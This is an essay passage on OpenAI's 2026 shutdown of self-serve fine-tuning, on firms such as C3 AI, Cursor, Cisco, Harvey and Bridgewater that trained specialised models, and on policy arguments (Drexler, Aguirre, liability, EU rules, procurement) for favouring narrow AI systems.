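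In 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service. On May 7 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new training job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

OpenAI told developers it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because it saw fewer uses that needed it (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Only a year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

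The explanation is plausible, but falling demand is weak evidence that training no longer helps. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three models that customers could train on examples: GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, all from April 2025. Customers therefore had to choose between prompting a newer model and training an older one. Many would choose the newer model even if training would have improved it further.

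The models that customers have already trained will also stop working soon. GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions shut down on October 23, 2026. On October 14, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would follow on January 14, 2027, which is three months' notice, half its usual minimum. A customer who trains a model in the last days of the fine-tuning service can use it for little more than a week. Digital Matters points out that the announcement gave no reason and that these customers have no other OpenAI model to retrain on.

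Developers objected immediately. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted. A reply predicted six months' notice, but customers got three. Posters also complained that OpenAI's new models had become much more expensive and that developers would have no room left to experiment. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises the broader objection that the big laboratories concentrate on a handful of uses and train their models to work with their own software, which makes the models less general. If that is right, customers are losing a way to adjust the models just when they may need it more.

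Sawers notes that in May 2026 companies could still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon, and that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for testing coding agents and supplying them with context. The article presents this approach as replacing fine-tuning.

### Companies that trained their own models

Other companies did more training in 2026. Lorica describes several besides Thomson Reuters that adapted an existing model. C3 AI had perhaps the clearest reason, because its software uses an in-house programming system that doesn't appear in public training data. On its own coding test, a model that could look up the relevant documents had a pass rate of only 11%. Adding agents and tools brought leading general models to about 60%, but each answer took around two minutes. C3 AI trained a model called Narwhal for work involving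 its own system, such as coding and customer support, and lets customers use any model on the rest of its platform.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer model from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It chose Kimi after testing several candidates on coding knowledge and on its own code. Cursor then trained the model in coding environments with tools like those in the editor. It still offers other companies' models alongside Composer, so customers can switch when another model suits the job better.

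Cisco continued training Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens about cybersecurity and now uses the resulting model in its security products. According to Cisco's 2025 technical report, the model matched the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini on certain security tasks. Neither was a leading model even then, so the report supports using Cisco's model to save money but not to get the best available answers.

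Reddit adapted a model using Amazon's Nova Forge, which supplies partly trained models and the systems for training them further. CNBC reported that the service costs $100,000 a year. The adapted model replaced several separate ones, so Reddit moved towards a broader model, although Lorica's article counts Reddit among the companies that specialise.

*Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), a *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, describes two more cases. In one, the legal AI company Harvey had the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 attempt legal tasks, discarded the wrong answers and trained the model on the right ones. Its score rose by about 40%, matching the leading models at an eleventh of the cost. But a few days before Harvey published the results, Anthropic released a new Opus model that scored higher.

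The investment firm Bridgewater may keep its lead for longer. Its experts first wrote detailed prompts, but accuracy levelled off below 80% because a prompt can contain only what an expert can put into words. The firm then worked with Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning services, to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on how its investors solve problems. The trained model reached 85% accuracy, made nearly 30% fewer errors than the leading models and cost a fourteenth as much. Other companies can't train on Bridgewater's private judgements, just as no provider can train on the judgements of the clinic's nurses unless the clinic shares them.

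The companies or their partners measured all these gains themselves, and companies whose attempts failed have little reason to publish. Most of these companies kept general models because a specialised model only pays for itself on work that is frequent or unusual. The rest of their work is too varied, and a newer general model may outperform a specialised one within months.

Cisco's model is the only one here known to have fewer than ten billion parameters, and even it can write on subjects other than security. These companies wanted lower costs, faster replies or knowledge that other models lacked. Their experience is evidence that training can be worthwhile, but none set out to build a model with firmly limited abilities.

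### Whether society should favour narrow systems

Buyers have little reason to want such limits. According to a slide from the Amplify survey (AI Engineer, 2026), 53% of respondents put abilities such as using tools among their top three considerations when choosing a model. These abilities also make a model more dangerous if its restrictions fail. If somebody misuses a general model to attack a stranger's computer, the harm falls on the stranger rather than on the thousands of companies whose fees helped pay for the model.

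Eric Drexler made an influential case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. Developers could automate AI research and use it to produce a new service for each new task. Together the services could do anything a general agent could, but each would have limited scope and resources.

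In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building them. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of these three properties, which Aguirre argues would provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

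Drexler and Aguirre would probably judge the clinic's wrapped general model differently. Drexler accepted that a system with broad knowledge can safely do a narrow job, so a general model allowed to return only a label comes close to one of these services. Aguirre treats generality as part of the danger, and the clinic's wrapper doesn't change the model the provider built and sells to everyone else.

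Critics of specialised models argue that general models will prevail because they are more useful. A company doesn't know what tasks it will have next year, and many tasks draw on several fields at once. If it uses specialised models, it has to divide the work among them, pass results between them and test each one. Specialised models also tend to need some broad training first, so somebody would still have to build general models even if most companies used specialised ones.

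The evidence since 2019 mostly supports the critics' view of what buyers prefer. Companies did adopt part of Drexler's structure. Of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied, 16 follow a sequence of tasks that people laid out in advance, but general models carry out most of those tasks. The critics' argument is weaker for jobs with fixed labels and thousands of examples, where models trained for the job often made fewer mistakes than general ones. It also doesn't address Aguirre's main concern, because the most useful product for each buyer can still put everyone else at risk.

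### What could change a buyer's choice

Liability is one way to make buyers or suppliers pay for that risk. Aguirre proposes strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless, for systems that combine the three dangerous traits, with lighter treatment for narrower ones. Providers would pass the cost on to customers. The clinic's bill for the general model would have to rise sixfold, from $5,000 to about $30,000 a year, before an encoder became cheaper, which is a lot to expect from liability insurance alone.

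Ordinary liability favours neither narrow nor general models. If a patient is harmed because a model sent an urgent message to the prescription queue, the injury is the same whichever kind of model it was. From December 9, 2026, new European Union rules will make manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, but they don't distinguish between the two kinds.

Lighter approval could help small models if regulators gave credit for limits they can verify, such as a final layer with five outputs. The EU AI Act has a similar-looking exemption. A system in one of its high-risk areas can avoid the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, and poses no significant risk. The clinic's sorter might not qualify, because its mistakes can injure people. More importantly, the exemption depends on the task, so a wrapped general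 model could qualify just as easily. The American option of approving planned changes in advance suits an encoder better, but it doesn't give credit for having fewer abilities.

Public buyers could act sooner by changing procurement rules. A health service could require every bidder for a contract to sort messages to test a small trained model and a general model on the same messages, and to state what each could do if its restrictions failed. Where labelled messages already exist, the rule would cost bidders little. It would also produce a comparison that most companies never make. The US government has recently favoured general models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates federal purchases, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency.
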